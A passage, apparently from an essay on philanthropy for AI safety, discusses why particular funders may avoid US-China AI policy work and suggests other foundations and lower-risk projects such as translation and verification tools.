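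Political exposure is mostly a reason for particular funders, rather than all funders, to stay away. Open Philanthropy similarly said in 2024 that some organisations might prefer donors without its connections to AI companies, and that local funders were a better fit for some policy groups outside the United States. It hoped that several other funders as large as Good Ventures would enter the field with different strengths.

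A suitable donor for US-China work might be a foundation outside the United States, or an older one with a long record in China and no stake in an AI company. The Australian Minderoo Foundation already helps fund the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, and the Packard Foundation supports the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Coefficient Giving could refer promising organisers to donors like these and pay for work that carries less political risk, such as training analysts, translating Chinese documents and developing verification tools. Even with referrals, good proposals could go unfunded if each funder assumes that another is better placed to pay.
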